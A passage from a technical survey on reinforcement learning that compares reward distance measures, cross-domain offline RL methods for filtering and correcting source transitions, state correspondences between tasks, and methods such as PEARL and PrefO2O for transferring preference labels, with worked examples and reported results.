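Training a policy is a slow way to discover that a reward is bad, and on a real robot it can be dangerous. EPIC, the distance between reward functions mentioned earlier, avoids it. EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form that removes potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

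It then measures how closely the two converted rewards correlate, giving a distance of 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random from the data. Computing EPIC therefore requires the reward for moving from any state to any other, such as from the mail room straight to the office. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contains such a transition, so a learned reward for it is likely to be wrong.

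Their distance, DARD, uses the same formula but draws the next states from a model of the transition law. For a move from the mail room to the corridor, it uses states the robot could reach from each of these rooms. This nearly avoids impossible transitions, but the last term can still include an impossible move from the kitchen to the corridor, because it pairs a state the robot could reach from the mail room with one it could reach from the corridor.

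To show the difference, Wulfe and colleagues built an artificial reward for the arm that was correct, apart from shaping, on every possible transition and random on the impossible ones. A policy trained on it scored 83.4, as good as one trained on the true reward. The artificial reward's distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.53 under EPIC. The preference reward led to a much worse policy than the reward fitted to numbers, but EPIC rated it slightly closer to the true reward, while DARD ranked the two correctly.

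If the dynamics stay the same, this favours DARD. Its advantage is less clear for transfer, because a transition that was impossible in the source may be common in the target. A reward that is random on such transitions is bad for the van, and DARD with the source's transition model would miss the problem. Wulfe and colleagues state that DARD assumes similar dynamics in deployment. With the target's transition model, DARD would compare rewards on the right transitions, but it would still need a trustworthy reward to compare with. DARD is also sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as they do for a robot that moves in tiny steps.

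In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) report that both distances have trouble with sparse data. In their example, a 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. They propose a distance that uses additional averages to tolerate missing transitions better. They also distinguish gaps caused by too few runs from gaps caused by the rules of movement. More source runs would fill gaps of the first kind, but they would never show the van staying at x, because nothing blocked the road in the source.

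### Filtering by dynamics and value

Cross-domain offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a large source dataset and a small target dataset, without further interaction. The methods change the source rewards, as DARA does, or filter, correct or generate transitions. Their results are normalised scores, where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100 in the target.

Earlier filters kept the source transitions that were most similar to the target's. Qiao and colleagues show how this can fail, using a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Half of their source data came from random behaviour on the target's robot, and half from an expert controlling a robot with a larger head. IGDF, a filter which selects transitions by dynamics alone, kept only the random behaviour, and the resulting policy scored 39. Their method, DVDF, also kept some of the expert's transitions, and its policy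 scored 67.

DVDF gives each source transition two scores. The first comes from a network that receives a state and action from the target data and several possible next states, one real and the rest from the source data. The network learns to score the real one highest, so a high score suggests that a transition fits the target's dynamics. The second is the action's advantage, which an offline algorithm estimates from the source data. DVDF adds the two scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, keeps the higher-scoring half of each batch, and gives transitions with higher scores more influence in training.

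The justification is a bound on how much the learned policy π̂ loses in the target:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \big|J_{\text{src}}(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{src}}(\pi_{\text{data}})\big| \;+\; \frac{2(1+\gamma)\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a} D_{\text{TV}}\big(P_{\text{src}},P_{\text{tar}}\big) \;+\; \varepsilon$$

J is the expected return, r_max is the largest possible reward, and π_data is the best policy that uses only actions found in the source data. The constant ε is the amount by which π_data falls short of the best source policy. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two laws assign to any set of next states. So the loss is small if the policy does well in the source and the laws are close everywhere.

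The constant in the middle term is so large that the bound is mainly useful as motivation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once the distance between the laws passes 0.5%. In a deterministic simulator, even a slight difference in the next state counts as a distance of 100%.

For the main test, Qiao and colleagues used four simulated robots and five levels of data quality, from random to expert. They restricted joints on the source robots, limiting most of those joints to 1% of their normal range or less. Each source dataset had about a million transitions, and the target data was a tenth of a standard dataset.

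| Method | Total over 20 tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the two datasets | 950.3 | 47.5 |
| IGDF | 1001.6 | 50.1 |
| IGDF with DVDF | 1164.7 | 58.2 |
| OTDF, another dynamics filter | 986.5 | 49.3 |
| OTDF with DVDF | 1172.3 | 58.6 |

Filtering by dynamics alone was hardly better than merging all the data. Adding the value score improved IGDF on 16 of the 20 tasks, including all eight with expert data, but with random data for the hopping robot, it lowered the task score from 13.0 to 3.3.

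The advantage comes from the source task, so it has the same weakness as regret labels. For the van, driving straight on from x has the highest possible advantage in the source, and only the dynamics score can show that this is useless in the target.

A single score for the difference in dynamics may be too coarse if the dynamics differ only in some places, as with a carpet in one room. Xia and colleagues group transitions with similar next states, estimate the difference within each group, and keep more source data where the dynamics agree. The benefit depends on the size of the change. For a running robot at the strongest gravity setting, 5.0, their method scored 71.1, compared with 20.9 for merging the datasets. At a setting of 2.0, it scored 28.0, compared with 31.1 for merging.

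### Correcting transitions

A transition that doesn't fit the target may still be repairable. In the rewired corridor, "middle, right, charger" is impossible, but "middle, left, charger" describes the same movement with the action that now produces it. Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, make such repairs automatically. Their method, STC, works in four steps:

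1. It trains an inverse model on the target data, which takes a state and the next state and predicts the action between them.
2. For each source transition, it keeps both states and replaces the action with the model's prediction.
3. It adjusts the recorded reward, using a reward model trained on the target data to estimate how the reward changes with the action.
4. A forward model, also trained on the target data, predicts the next state from the old action and from the new one. STC accepts the correction if the new action's error is small enough compared with the old one's.

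The van example shows why the reward needs adjusting. After the tree falls, the only way from x to the depot is the detour. Replacing "straight on" with "detour" makes the transition possible, but without a new reward the detour would appear to carry a penalty of 1 instead of 9.

The check in the fourth step matters because the models learn from little data. When Yan and colleagues corrected every transition, results improved in some environments and became much worse in others. The check can still be loose, and in some environments they accepted corrections with up to five times the error of the original transition. When STC rejects a correction, it keeps the original transition, so impossible transitions can remain in the training data.

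Here the target robot was the altered one, with gravity halved or some of its body parts resized, and the target data contained only about 5,000 transitions. Over 24 tasks, STC scored 1045.2 in total (43.6 on average), compared with 818.1 for OTDF, the best of the other methods, and 677.6 for merging the datasets. When friction was halved instead, STC's lead over merging was smaller, at 675.6 to about 637 over 12 tasks, perhaps because friction changed the dynamics less. The comparison with merging somewhat favours STC, because Yan and colleagues reported STC's best result from several settings in each environment, while merging used one fixed setting. DVDF's scores can't be compared directly with STC's because they come from different changes and much more target data.

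### Training for the worst case

The target may change after training, for instance as a robot's joints wear out. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, trained a hopping robot with IGDF and then restricted its joints during testing. The score fell by 40.9% under a medium restriction and 72.4% under a severe one, and it fell further with less target data.

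The DROCO method trains several models of the target's dynamics. For each source transition, every model predicts the next state, and DROCO favours the prediction with the lowest value over the recorded outcome. For the van, a model that had learned about the tree would predict that the van stays at x, so the old record of reaching the depot would count for less. DROCO treats target transitions normally.

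Over 16 tasks with restricted joints in the source, DROCO scored 1105.2 in total, compared with 969.8 for OTDF. In a test with a running robot, DROCO's score fell by 19.3% under a mild joint restriction after training, while the scores of IGDF and OTDF fell by more than half. DROCO's score fell by 42.1% under a mild change in the robot's body, which the source data did not include. Caution can also lower performance, and DROCO was not the best method on seven of the 16 tasks.

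### When the reward comes from preferences

DVDF, STC, DROCO and the method of Xia and colleagues all assume that the two tasks have the same states, actions and reward function, and that every recorded transition includes its reward. Preference data labels segments but doesn't include rewards for transitions. One could fit a reward function to the source labels and use it to estimate the missing rewards, but the experiments with these methods don't test how well they would then work.

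The fitted reward would affect the final policy, and also which transitions DVDF keeps as valuable and how STC adjusts the reward for a corrected action. Its errors are likely to be largest on transitions that occur only in the target. Suppose a filter correctly removes the van's old runs through x, and the target data correctly shows the van staying at x. If the fitted reward for staying there is +0.1 instead of −1, endless attempts are worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, and the policy still sends the van to the tree instead of the depot.

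Selecting data separately for fitting the reward and training the policy therefore makes sense. If the judge adds up rewards, one can fit the reward to all the labelled source segments, including those that are impossible in the target, and filter or correct transitions only when training the policy. The fitting needs the original segments because the judge never saw the corrected ones. A corrected segment's label still holds if the reward depends only on the places visited, but it could reverse if the reward penalises energy use and the new actions use more. New labels are most useful for transitions that are likely in the target and missing from the source.

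If the tasks represent their states differently, someone has to match the states before any of this works. The ratio compares the probabilities of the same transition in both tasks, and the filter checks whether a source transition resembles the target's.

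## Matching states when the state spaces differ

If the states of two tasks match exactly, we can prove which preference labels from the source task are valid in the target task. But checking that the match is exact requires knowing the target task's reward, which is what we are reusing the labels to learn.

### Exact correspondences

Let f map each target state to a source state, and g each target action to a source action. Together they form a homomorphism between the two decision processes if every target transition from s to s′ under action a satisfies

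$$r_{\text{src}}\big(f(s), g(a), f(s')\big) = r_{\text{tar}}(s,a,s')$$

and every source state z satisfies

$$P_{\text{src}}\big(z \mid f(s), g(a)\big) = \sum_{s' :\, f(s') = z} P_{\text{tar}}(s' \mid s,a)$$

The reward equation requires corresponding transitions to have the same reward. The transition equation requires the source action to lead to z with the same probability that the target action leads to some state that f maps to z. Every source action must also correspond to some target action, so that the target robot can do whatever the source robot can.

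Several target states may share one source state. Suppose the new building has two corridors side by side, and going north from the mail room leads to each with probability 0.45. If f maps both to the old corridor, their probabilities add up to 0.9, which matches the probability of reaching that corridor in the old building.

Partial-return labels need only the reward equation, which keeps every segment's partial return the same. Regret labels need both equations, and the two tasks must have the same discount factor. The proof computes the optimal values step by step:

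1. Start with a value of zero for every state in both tasks.
2. Replace each state's value with the highest expected reward plus discounted next value that any action offers. If corresponding states had equal values before this update, the two equations make them equal afterwards.
3. Repeated updates converge to V\*. Corresponding states therefore have the same optimal value, corresponding actions have the same Q\*, and corresponding segments have the same regret.

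The reward equation can hold while the transition equation fails. Suppose the new task adds a lobby between the corridor and the office, and f maps both the corridor and the lobby to the old corridor. Moving from the corridor to the lobby then corresponds to a wheel slip in the old corridor, and both earn −1, so the reward equation holds. The transition equation fails because going east from the old corridor usually led straight to the office, while going east from the new corridor never does.

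The target run through the corridor and lobby and a source run with one slip in the corridor both have a partial return of 7. The kitchen run has a partial return of 6 in both buildings. A judge who adds up rewards therefore prefers the corridor run 73% of the time in both buildings. A judge who compares regret prefers it 86% of the time in the source but only 53% in the target, where the corridor route is barely better than the kitchen route. A second lobby would lower the 53% to 20% and make the label wrong.

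Few real tasks match exactly. Bisimulation distances measure how far two states are from satisfying the equations. If the tasks share their actions, the distance between a target state s and a source state z is

$$d(s,z) = \max_a \Big[\, \big|r_{\text{tar}}(s,a) - r_{\text{src}}(z,a)\big| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P_{\text{tar}}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_{\text{src}}(\cdot \mid z,a)\big) \Big]$$

Here the rewards are averages over next states, and W_d is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The optimal values of s and z differ by at most d(s, z), so regret labels stay approximately right when these distances are small.

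Partial-return labels can stay valid even when the reward equation holds only approximately. If corresponding rewards differ by at most δ, the difference in partial return between two L-step segments changes by at most 2Lδ. With δ = 0.01 and 50-step segments, a label stays valid if the partial returns of its two segments differ by more than 1.

### Tasks with matching optimal behaviour

All of this requires the target's reward. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, avoid it by matching optimal behaviour instead. They assume deterministic transitions and call a state–action pair optimal if some optimal policy produces it. Their maps from target to source, which they call a reduction, must meet three conditions:

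- If a target pair maps to an optimal source pair, the target pair is optimal too.
- Every state and action in an optimal source pair has at least one counterpart in the target.
- On the pairs that map to optimal source pairs, the next states also correspond.

Kim and colleagues call two tasks alignable if such maps exist in either direction. With a reduction from target to source, a robot can translate its current state into a source state, find the action an optimal source policy would take there, and translate that action back. They prove that the resulting policy is optimal in the target under a further technical assumption.

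A reduction guarantees much less about preference labels. It doesn't constrain the sizes of the rewards, so labels based on partial return may reverse in the target task. For labels based on regret, a target segment has no regret if its source counterpart has none, so no other target segment can be better, though one may tie with it. If both source segments have some regret, the reduction doesn't show which target segment is worse.

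Kim and colleagues find the maps using demonstrations of several other tasks in both domains. The demonstrations need not be paired or synchronised. Each additional task rules out some maps, so the remaining ones are more likely to work on a new task. In a test with a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, their learned state map had an average error of 0.18, compared with 1.62 for the best alternative. However, the method requires experts who can already perform related tasks in the target domain.

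### How PEARL matches segments

PEARL, by Liu and colleagues, needs neither rewards nor expert demonstrations from the target task. It takes M labelled source segments x₁, …, x_M and N unlabelled target segments y₁, …, y_N. It matches whole segments rather than states, using only the distances between segments of the same task.

1. They write each segment as one long list of numbers and compute the distance between every two source segments, d_s(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and every two target segments, d_t(yⱼ, yⱼ′).

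2. They look for a transport matrix T, in which Tᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that matches xᵢ with yⱼ. Every source segment has a total weight of 1/M, and every target segment 1/N. The best matrix minimises the Gromov–Wasserstein cost:

$$\min_T \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\, T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}$$

The cost is low if segments that are close together in the source match segments that are close together in the target, and likewise for segments that are far apart.

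3. They compute a pseudo-label for each target pair as a weighted sum of the source labels:

$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_i \sum_{i' \neq i} T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}\, z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

The label z is 0 if the first segment in a pair is better and 1 if the second is. A source pair gets more weight if its two segments match the two target segments well.

4. They rescale the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Anything above 0.5 becomes a label of 1, and everything else becomes 0.

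PEARL's Meta-World experiments use four source segments and four target segments (M = N = 4). Two of the source segments come from a good policy and two from a random one. A clustering algorithm divides the available target segments into two groups, and PEARL takes two from each. If every source segment matches exactly one target segment, each match has a weight of 1/4. A source label of 1 then gives the matching target pair a pseudo-label of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is why the pseudo-labels need rescaling.

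The rescaling has no separate label for a tie, and it can give near-ties a false preference. Suppose y₁ and y₂ each match both x₁ and x₂ with weight 1/8. Their pseudo-label is 1/64 in either order, while clear pairs in the same batch may get 0 or 4/64. After rescaling, the near-tie gets 0.25 in either order, so whichever segment comes first is labeled as better. Storing 0.5 for such pairs, or dropping them, would avoid this contradiction.

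### What the distances leave out

The cost in step 2 contains no labels, rewards or transition probabilities. PEARL uses the source labels only after choosing the match, so the calculation does not ensure that good segments match good ones.

Suppose the source task is to open a drawer and the target task is to close it. Each has one clip of the arm pulling and one of it pushing. The distance between the two clips is 3 in the source and 4 in the target. Matching pull with pull and push with push gives a cost of

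$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (3-4)^2 = 0.5$$

Matching pull with push has the same cost as matching pull with pull, because each task has only one distance. But the first match gives the correct label, whereas the second reverses it. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues use starts with equal weights for all matches, and in this example every update leaves them equal. Both orders of the target pair therefore get a pseudo-label of 1/16, and rescaling keeps the two labels equal, so neither order is preferred.

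With more segments, the distances usually favour one match, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose each task has two successes and two failures, at these distances:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two successes | 0.1 | 2 |
| Between the two failures | 2 | 0.1 |
| Between any success and any failure | 3 | 3 |

Matching source successes to target failures and source failures to target successes makes all the distances agree, so the cost is zero. The best one-to-one match that pairs successes with successes has a cost of 0.90. The zero-cost match reverses the labels of all four pairs that contain a success and a failure. Even if the labels of the other two pairs are right, only two of the six labels are correct, which is worse than guessing.

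PEARL's algorithm also moves towards this match. Starting from equal weights, its first update favours matching source segments that are far from the other source segments with target segments that are far from the other target segments. Each source failure and each target success has a total distance of 8 to the other three segments in its task, compared with 6.1 for each source success and each target failure.

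This pattern could easily occur. In the source task, a good policy may press a button in nearly the same way every time, while random failures vary. In the target task, a robot might succeed by lifting a cup by its handle or its rim, but fail by getting stuck in the same place each time. PEARL therefore assumes that good and bad behaviour have a similar geometry in both tasks. This assumption probably held for many Meta-World pairs, since most transferred labels were correct there.

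The geometry also depends on how the states are recorded. Multiplying every distance in a task by the same number doesn't change the best match, because the total weight in each row and column of T is fixed. But changing the units of only one measurement can affect the match. If a program records the gripper's opening in millimetres instead of metres, differences in the opening count a thousand times as much and may outweigh differences in the positions of the arm and the object.

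PEARL can also match segments whose events run in opposite orders. It compares segments within each task step by step, so the distances between them depend on the order of events. But reversing every target segment leaves the distances between target segments unchanged, so the match stays the same.

### When the method preserves optimality

Gromov–Wasserstein matching has a guarantee, but it covers imitation rather than preference labels. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2022) train a robot to imitate an expert with a different body. Their method compares how often the robot's and the expert's policies visit their states and actions, and rewards the robot when the distances between its state–action pairs resemble those between the expert's.

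The paper's theorem assumes one-to-one maps between the states and between the actions of the two tasks. These maps must preserve distances, rewards, transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states. Under these conditions, a policy that minimises the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to an optimal expert policy is isomorphic to an optimal policy in the target task, meaning that a one-to-one map between the two policies' state–action pairs preserves both the distances between pairs and how often each pair occurs.

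The theorem therefore assumes an exact correspondence as well as matching distances, and even then an isomorphic policy need not be optimal. In one experiment by Fickinger and colleagues, the target was a mirror image of the expert's maze. Every policy isomorphic to an optimal one was also optimal there, and the method found such a policy. In another, a simulated two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. It learned to move forwards or backwards depending on the random seed, although only moving forwards was optimal.

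The conditions aren't always necessary in practice. The method also trained a cart to swing up a pole from a single pendulum demonstration, although the state–action space has three dimensions for the pendulum and five for the cart. For the walker, Fickinger and colleagues suggest running the method with several seeds to find an optimal policy. But someone then has to decide which result is better, and judging the forward run against the backward one produces a preference label from the target task.

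### Using preferences to choose the correspondence

Methods that match domains without any feedback from the target may be unable to tell the right correspondence from a wrong one, however much unlabelled data they have. Huang and Hsieh (2024) call this the correspondence identifiability issue in *Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for RL via Preference Consistency*. For example, the two ends of a corridor may differ only in that one has a charger, where the agent is rewarded. If we swap "left" with "right" and each place with its mirror image, every transition remains correct, so transitions alone don't show which end has the reward.

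*Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source task is a three-by-three grid where an agent can move only up or right. The agent earns 0.5 for finding a treasure in the top-left corner and 1 for reaching the exit in the top-right corner. The target task is the same grid with its positions written in binary. One candidate correspondence maps the best target run to the source run that passes through the treasure, and another maps it to a source run that misses the treasure.

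Many methods test a correspondence by cycle consistency, which checks that translated steps obey the other domain's dynamics and that translating them back gives the original steps. Both candidates pass both checks exactly, because both source runs consist of legal moves. The rewards distinguish them, since the run through the treasure earns 1.5 and the other earns 1.

Huang and Hsieh propose using preferences instead of rewards. Their principle of cross-domain preference consistency states that if the judge prefers one target segment to another, the corresponding source segments should be ranked in the same order. Their algorithm trains a state decoder, which translates states between the domains, with a loss that penalises disagreements between the two rankings. The robot then acts using a form of model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead and then replans. They report more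 effective transfer with less data than the best existing methods in simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

If a source reward is available, one simple way to write such a loss for a state map f and action map g is

$$\text{loss}(f,g) = -\sum_{\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2} \log \text{logistic}\Big(G_{\text{src}}\big(f,g;\sigma_1\big) - G_{\text{src}}\big(f,g;\sigma_2\big)\Big)$$

The sum is over target pairs in which the judge preferred σ₁, and G_src is the partial return of the corresponding source segment. This is the usual loss for fitting a reward, except that the reward is held fixed and the correspondence is fitted instead. In the corridor, suppose the judge prefers a target clip that ends at the left-hand charger. If the source charger is on the right, this preference is likely under the mirrored correspondence and unlikely under the unmirrored one.

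Low loss on the preference labels doesn't guarantee that the map matches states that play the same role in both tasks, because a flexible map could send every preferred segment to the same good source segment. Requiring the map to respect the dynamics as well rules out many of these solutions, so preferences work best as a supplement to dynamics matching.

Chen and colleagues use the target's rewards. Their loss measures the gap between the source's estimate of an action's value, once translated, and the target reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Their method, QAvatar, then combines the translated source estimate with one learned in the target, giving less weight to whichever has larger errors. For instance, a source estimate with three times the error of the target estimate gets a weight of one quarter.

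The final scores show how much target feedback can help:

| Method | Target reward used? | Door opening | Table wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMD, matches dynamics | No | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| SAC, learns from scratch | Yes | 94.8 | 47.6 |
| QAvatar | Yes | 216.6 | 76.6 |

CMD had a harder problem because it had no access to the target's rewards, so these scores don't isolate the effect of a wrong correspondence. QAvatar's door-opening score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 131. Preferences contain less information than the rewards QAvatar receives.

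### How few labels can be enough

Choosing between two correspondences takes far fewer labels than learning a reward. Suppose one correspondence predicts that the judge will prefer the first segment of each target pair, and the other predicts the second. If the true partial returns differ by 2, the judge gives the right answer 88% of the time. If we then choose the correspondence that matches most of the judge's answers, we will be right 88% of the time with one label, 96% with three and nearly 99% with five.

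The labels must cover pairs for which the candidates predict different preferences. In the corridor, comparing a clip that ends at the charger with one that ends at the other end distinguishes the candidates, but comparing two clips that both end in the middle doesn't. More candidates also require more labels. Even if the judge never errs, no comparison is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining candidates, so choosing among 1,000 can take ten labels or more.

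It also matters whether we use the correct target labels to fit the reward or to choose the match. Liu and colleagues used them to fit the reward when they tested PEARL with 5 to 20 correct target labels and transferred labels for the rest of a training set of 100. If a symmetry has reversed the other 80 labels, 20 correct ones on similar pairs will be too few to offset them. If we first test the match with the same 20 labels, we will almost certainly detect the reversal, and we can then flip the 80 labels or choose the other match.

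PEARL would need a change to benefit fully from this, because it computes a new match for each set of four target segments. Correcting one set doesn't correct the next, and some sets may be reversed while others are not. A single state correspondence for the whole task, like the one Huang and Hsieh learn, applies each correction everywhere. However, if a correspondence is right for reaching the drawer but wrong for moving it, labels that compare only reaching won't expose the mistake. Some target labels should therefore compare what happens after the arm touches the handle.

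## What experiments on label transfer have found

In experiments, transferred labels are often right, even between fairly different tasks. It is harder to tell why a label is right or wrong, because the tasks usually differ in objects, goals and physics at once.

Early work on preferences and task transfer collected new preferences about the target task instead of reusing labels. *Task Transfer by Preference-Based Cost Learning* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2018) started from recorded runs of one task, such as a robot moving in any direction. An expert picked the runs that suited a new task, such as moving forwards. A program then learned a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) from those runs and generated more for the expert to choose from. The method allowed the goal to change but assumed that the environment stayed the same.

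### How accurate PEARL's labels are

PEARL, from 2024, needs no preferences about the target task. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten pairs of tasks. A program used the true reward to label all six pairs of the four source trajectories (two good, two random), and from these PEARL produced between 100 and 1,000 labels for each target task. In eight of the ten pairs, the labels came from pressing a button or closing a faucet:

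| Target task | Accuracy, labels from button pressing | Accuracy, labels from faucet closing |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Closing a door | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Opening a drawer | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 69.5% | 68.4% |

In the other two pairs, the labels came from the task of fitting a nut over a rod. They were 70.0% accurate for moving a can and 63.2% accurate for lifting a cube. The mean over all ten pairs was 74.9%, while guessing would give about 50%.

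With a standard reward model, policies succeeded 71.2% of the time on average when trained on transferred labels and 83.8% when trained on correct ones. Liu and colleagues also designed a reward model to tolerate wrong labels, which predicts a distribution for each reward instead of a single number. With this model, policies trained on transferred labels succeeded 78.1% of the time. Comparing that figure with 83.8% understates the harm from wrong labels, because the two come from different reward models.

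More source data didn't make the labels more accurate. Accuracy for opening a drawer was 76.6% with 4 source trajectories, 77.6% with 8 and 76.6% with 16. One would expect this if most errors come from matching trajectories wrongly, since extra source labels don't correct a bad match.

Liu and colleagues conclude from two correlations that accuracy depends on task similarity. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.43 with one measure of the distance between tasks over the eight pairs in the table, and −0.67 with another measure, based on codes that a neural network learns for each task, over all ten pairs. They give a standard set of simulated locomotion tasks as an example of tasks that differ enough to make PEARL perform less well.

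I would not rely much on these correlations. Even if the eight pairs were independent, a correlation at least as strong as −0.43 would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time. The pairs aren't independent. In the table, changing the target task affects accuracy a lot, while changing the source task hardly affects it, except for closing a door, so the eight pairs provide little more information than four. Accuracy may depend mostly on how easy it is to tell good runs of the target task from bad ones, whatever the source.

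### Success with wrong labels

The transferred labels were least accurate for the task of lifting a cube, yet policies trained on them succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% for policies trained on correct labels. This difference is well within the variation between runs. Another algorithm, which learns a policy without fitting a reward, did better with correct labels, succeeding 92.4% of the time compared with 81.6% with transferred ones.

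A high success rate may only show that training is robust to wrong labels. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, randomly flipped some of the human labels for a simulated two-legged walker. One of the methods they then tested used the same standard reward model as Liu and colleagues and the same algorithm for training a policy on recorded data.

| Labels flipped | Correlation of learned and true reward | Policy's score |
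|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 109.7 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored 107.6. With 20% of the labels flipped, the learned reward was almost uncorrelated with the true one, but the policy was as good as before. The low correlation may overstate the damage to the reward, since potential shaping can lower it without changing the best policy. More likely, the policy did well because much of the recorded data came from an expert and the training algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. With more mixed data from a hopping robot, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the score from 74.5 to 58.7.

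The target data may have helped PEARL in the same way. For the Meta-World tasks, Liu and colleagues collected it by training a policy on the target task with 2,000 to 8,000 correct labels. PEARL used the trajectories from this training without the labels, but the trajectories probably included competent behaviour. Someone with a new task and no labels would not have such data. But the data wasn't enough by itself. Labels based on a simple measure of similarity between trajectories led to only 38.1% success on these tasks, compared with 84.0% for PEARL.

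Random flips are also easier to tolerate than systematic errors. Suppose the judge prefers a segment with probability P. After we flip 40% of the labels at random, the share of labels that favour this segment is

$$0.6P + 0.4(1-P) = 0.4 + 0.2P$$

This is above one half exactly when P is, so with enough labels we can still tell which segment is better. But if a method transfers every label of a certain kind wrongly, collecting more labels of that kind only makes us more confident in the wrong conclusion.

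PEARL's errors could be partly of each kind. Each set of four target segments contains six pairs. If PEARL got five pairs right in most sets, but only one in sets where it matched good runs with bad ones, an accuracy of 75% would mean that it had mismatched runs this way in one set in eight. A reward fitted to all the sets would mostly follow the correct majority of labels, which might explain why the policies did so well. Checking this would require the accuracy for each set and each kind of comparison, not just the average.

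### A learned space for preferences

PrefO2O, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, learns a common description of preferences from several source tasks and matches trajectories in that form. It works in four steps:

1. Once each task's own network has put the states and actions in a common form, a shared network summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers.
2. For each labelled pair, the program subtracts one summary from the other, and another network compresses the difference. Training encourages this network to keep whatever predicts the label, and to give the compressed differences a similar average and spread in every source task.
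3. The program also fits a reward to the source labels, with the trajectory summaries as inputs.
4. In the target task, the policy starts training on this reward. The program matches pairs of its new trajectories to source pairs, using the same kind of matching as PEARL, and gives each target pair the label with the most weight among its matches. A label counts for less if the matches disagree or if the target pair is unlike the source pairs.

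The matching in step 4 could still reverse the labels. If the two clips in each pair are in random order, every difference between them is as likely as its opposite, so a match that reverses every label may fit the distances about as well as the correct one. Wang and colleagues report that the labels were usually right, so something else must favour the correct match, perhaps an asymmetry in the learned space.

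People gave 100 labels for each source task, and most target tasks had two or three source tasks. On eight target tasks, PrefO2O's policies matched or beat policies trained on correct target labels, and sometimes those trained on the true reward. Part of this advantage probably comes from starting with a pretrained reward, since the other policies learned from scratch. When the source labels came from a different robot, performance dropped by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

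PEARL's labels became much less accurate with a different robot. Wang and colleagues say the labels' accuracy fell to "a small fraction" of its level with the same robot, though they show the accuracies only in a chart. If nearly every pair has a clear winner, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, so an accuracy far below that would mean most labels were reversed and flipping them all would make them more accurate.

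They report the same collapse for RL-VLM-F, which is harder to explain. RL-VLM-F uses GPT-4o to compare images of the target task and needs no source labels, so changing the source robot should not affect it. The two settings probably differed in some other way too, which may also have affected PEARL.

Wang and colleagues modified two of the methods they compared with PrefO2O. They padded PEARL's inputs and moved it from recorded data to their own training loop, where the policy keeps collecting new data. They gave Hejna and Sadigh's meta-learning method only 100 labels per source task, plus 100 for the target task, and it performed poorly. They describe the original version as using roughly ten thousand source labels, but it used 1.5 million. The test shows that the method needs a lot of data, but not how well it works with that much.

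The PrefO2O experiments tested the method with one component removed at a time. Removing the learned space lowered performance most consistently. Removing the pretrained reward mainly slowed early training, and on several tasks the policy later caught up. No experiment kept the pretrained reward but left out the transferred labels, so it is unclear how much the labels add. These tests also all used source tasks with the same robot as the target, so they don't show which component makes transfer between robots possible.

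Giving less weight to unfamiliar pairs helped most when the source tasks lacked something important. For example, the source tasks for cube stacking included lifting and placing, but not precise stacking. Wang and colleagues expect transfer to remain difficult when the target depends on a kind of behaviour that no source task contains.

The learned space seems to represent mainly how the arm approaches an object. The pairs' positions along its preference direction were most closely related to progress towards the object, less to the straightness of the path, and least to the smoothness of the movement. Most tabletop tasks involve approaching something, which may be why the labels transfer so widely. Transfer from opening a drawer to closing it would be a harder test, because the two tasks share only the approach.

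On a real robot arm, PrefO2O's policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for PEARL's. The physics changed from simulation to reality only after the labels had been used in training, so these trials tested the policies rather than the labels.

Rajaram and colleagues used 500 labelled pairs for the one-legged hopper to create a reward for the two-legged walker. They matched the two robots by hand, copying the data for the hopper's leg to represent a second leg. A program then learned what the preferred hopper runs had in common and rewarded the walker for behaving similarly.

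The resulting policy scored only a few points less than one trained on the walker's own labels. Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is physically unrealistic, because a good walker doesn't move both legs together. The small gap is encouraging, but we can't tell from the policy's score how accurately the transferred reward ranks the walker's runs, because flipping 20% of the walker's own labels also lowered their method's score by only about two points on the same data.

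### Recognising a named style

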